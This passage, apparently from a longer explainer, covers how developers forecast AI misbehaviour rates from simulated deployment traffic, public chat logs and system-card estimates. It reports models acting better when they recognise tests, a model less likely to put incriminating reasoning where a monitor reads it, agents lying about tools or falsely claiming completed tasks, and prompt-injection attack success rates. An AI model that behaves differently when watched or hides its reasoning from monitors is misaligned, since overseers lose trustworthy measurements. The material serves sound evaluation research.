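Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent may edit files and send requests over a network, and its next step depends on what comes back. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it then stood, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge tried to tell the real continuation from the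 simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would be guessing. A continuation can look realistic and still contain too few failures, so the failure rates need checking too. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's coding traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margin of error of the real ones.

#### Drift in use

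Changes in prompts caused fairly small errors here, but each new model was a modest update to the same product. A model newly able to control a computer would attract requests that no earlier log contains. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can't capture how users change their writing after several exchanges with the new model. However, OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments.

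Rates can also drift while the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. The researchers now think it would be better to sample only the latest traffic. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the measurement period for GPT-5.4.

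Over longer periods the changes can be large. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, the public log of free ChatGPT conversations. Self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, made up less than 10% of conversations in most months of 2023 and 2024 but 60% in June 2025. Because WildChat is an opt-in sample, the increase may reflect a change in who used the free service. Either way, a test drawn from the 2023 logs would have poorly represented the same website's traffic two years later.

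### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The recorded failure rate is then too low, which is a form of measurement error.

Let a be the share of test prompts that the model takes for a test, and b the share of real prompts that it mistakes for one. If the prompts are otherwise alike, the bias is

(a − b) × (failure rate when it suspects a test − failure rate when it doesn't)

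Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in conversations it labels as tests and 4% of the time in all others. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real traffic, and it labelled 5.38% of the real ones as tests. If the model mislabelled real traffic at the same rate, it would fail 3.84% of the time in deployment. An evaluation that it always labelled as a test would produce a failure rate of 1%. The simulation, which GPT-5.2 labelled as a test 5.12% of the time, would produce a rate of 3.85%.

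| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Model reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning considered how someone might grade or monitor it. The two columns differ most for AIME, whose questions are obviously from an exam but give the model little reason to consider grading or monitoring. A model can therefore recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. To identify tests, GPT-5.2 relied heavily on format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people doing schoolwork or trying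 out the chatbot.

Newer models recognise simulations more often, at least in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of its lower rate.

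In this simulation, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53%. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%, which makes it less likely that test recognition explains the improvement. But the monitor judges misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 50% of Astra's, the real totals would be about 91 for Sol and 68 for Astra, a reduction of about a quarter.

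Because Astra was aware of being tested, the safety organisation Apollo Research did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

### Forecasting from old public logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public logs could be used instead, using 100,000 random WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were correct in 63.9% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

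An average error below threefold is surprisingly good for logs that don't meet several of the premises. The users chose to take part, the conversations were years old, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. WildChat's mix of uses also differs from ChatGPT's overall. Ma and colleagues classified 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global data, although they caution that the two sources differ in period and method. An error this small suggests that, for many failures, the model's tendencies matter more than the exact mix of prompts.

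In the post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined the same question with two more models, OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, so their figures differ from the paper's. Hiding a model's full reasoning from the grader, since outsiders usually can't see it, raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper and from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the post. Across the five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. This accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled.

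WildChat did much worse on the six kinds of failure most closely linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure can't be on the same scale as the post's average error of 3.6-fold for misalignment, because the six make up three-quarters of the misalignment categories and no error of this type can be smaller than 1. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but a separate statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors for the agentic categories. The errors are larger because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools.

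Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had results from Petri, an automated safety test developed by Anthropic, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This agreement does not show that either test predicts real failure rates, which the researchers could not check without private traffic from the other companies. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's replies.

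### Forecasts in later system cards

Outsiders can hold a company to the forecasts it publishes if someone checks them. OpenAI has included simulations in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gave experimental estimates for ChatGPT traffic and warned of significant biases in some of them. The estimates covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations because other safeguards operate in the live product.

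OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, 40% more often than in a simulation of GPT-5.5, and bad responses on mental health in 0.02%, about 40% less often. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

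To check the simulation, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Because the prompts were the same, these figures include only the error from the simulated environment, and real forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since April. For harassment, the forecast fell from 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but the July simulations found no significant difference between the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI produced or graded the replies.

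OpenAI promised in July to make fair validation a priority. In September, the simulation in the GPT-6 Astra card covered coding work inside the company, and the chapter on disallowed content had no forecast for ChatGPT traffic. There is some evidence that the internal simulations predict real changes. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use.

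### When a representative sample is the wrong one

A uniform sample of traffic is the right choice for estimating how often common failures occur, but a poor way to look for rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

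If a random sample of n conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of a million with no failures is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per million. For a service with a billion conversations a month, that would be 3,000 failures a month, which might be tolerable for rude replies but not for working instructions for a weapon. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

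#### Oversampling with a correction

Developers often have some idea which kinds of conversation are dangerous. Suppose, for example, that one kind of failure occurs only in conversations about toxic chemicals, which make up 1% of traffic, and that the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of those conversations. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000.

| | Uniform sample | Sample from the risky 1% |
|---|---|---|
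| Conversations tested | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of seeing none | 37% | Almost zero |
| Estimated overall rate | Failures ÷ 100,000 | 0.01 × failures ÷ 100,000 |

Multiplying by 0.01 corrects for the oversampling, as weights do in any stratified sample. With 100 failures, the estimate is 1 per 100,000, give or take about 0.2. A uniform sample would need 10 million conversations to be as precise. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of Deployment Simulation.

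Oversampling the risky stratum also reduces the share of false alarms among the replies a grader flags. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, a uniform sample of 100,000 yields about ten false alarms for each real failure. A sample from the risky stratum yields about one false alarm for every ten real failures.

#### Failures outside the stratum

The correction assumes that the rest of the traffic is safe. If the other 99% also fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the true overall rate is nearly twice the estimate, and sampling more from the risky 1% would not reveal the error.

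The developer can guard against this by testing some ordinary conversations too, but it takes many of them to be sure that failures there are rare. Suppose the developer runs 80,000 tests on the risky stratum and 20,000 on everything else. If the 20,000 contain no failures, the failure rate in ordinary conversations could still be as high as 15 per 100,000, many times the estimate for the whole service. Lowering that limit to 1 per 100,000 would take 300,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure among the 20,000 would raise the overall estimate from 1 to about 6 per 100,000, because each of those conversations represents many others.

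The stratum also has to be defined carefully. A keyword filter for toxic chemicals might miss conversations in another language or in slang, which would then count as ordinary traffic.

#### New uses

Oversampling can only select more often from conversations that already exist. If a new model can run a laboratory robot but nobody has asked the old model to do so, dangerous requests of that kind have no chance of being selected. Developers can write such requests themselves or have a language model play the users, but to estimate a deployment rate from the results, they would have to guess how often people will make these requests.

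#### Adversaries

People who want to misuse a model try different wordings until one works, then reuse and share it, so their prompts aren't a random selection. A failure that ordinary users meet once in 10 million conversations could become routine for anyone who knows the right wording. Past traffic is a poor guide to how often such a failure will occur, because attackers will send a prompt more often once they learn that it works.

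A more useful estimand for this purpose is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The security company Gray Swan measured something similar for the GPT-6 Astra card, using 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

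Even these figures cover only attacks that people had already invented and Gray Swan had chosen, so developers also search directly for the worst case. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for prompts that would defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards across many kinds of request. Finding no such prompt doesn't put an upper limit on the risk, as a random sample with no failures would, because the next attacker may try prompts that the search didn't cover.
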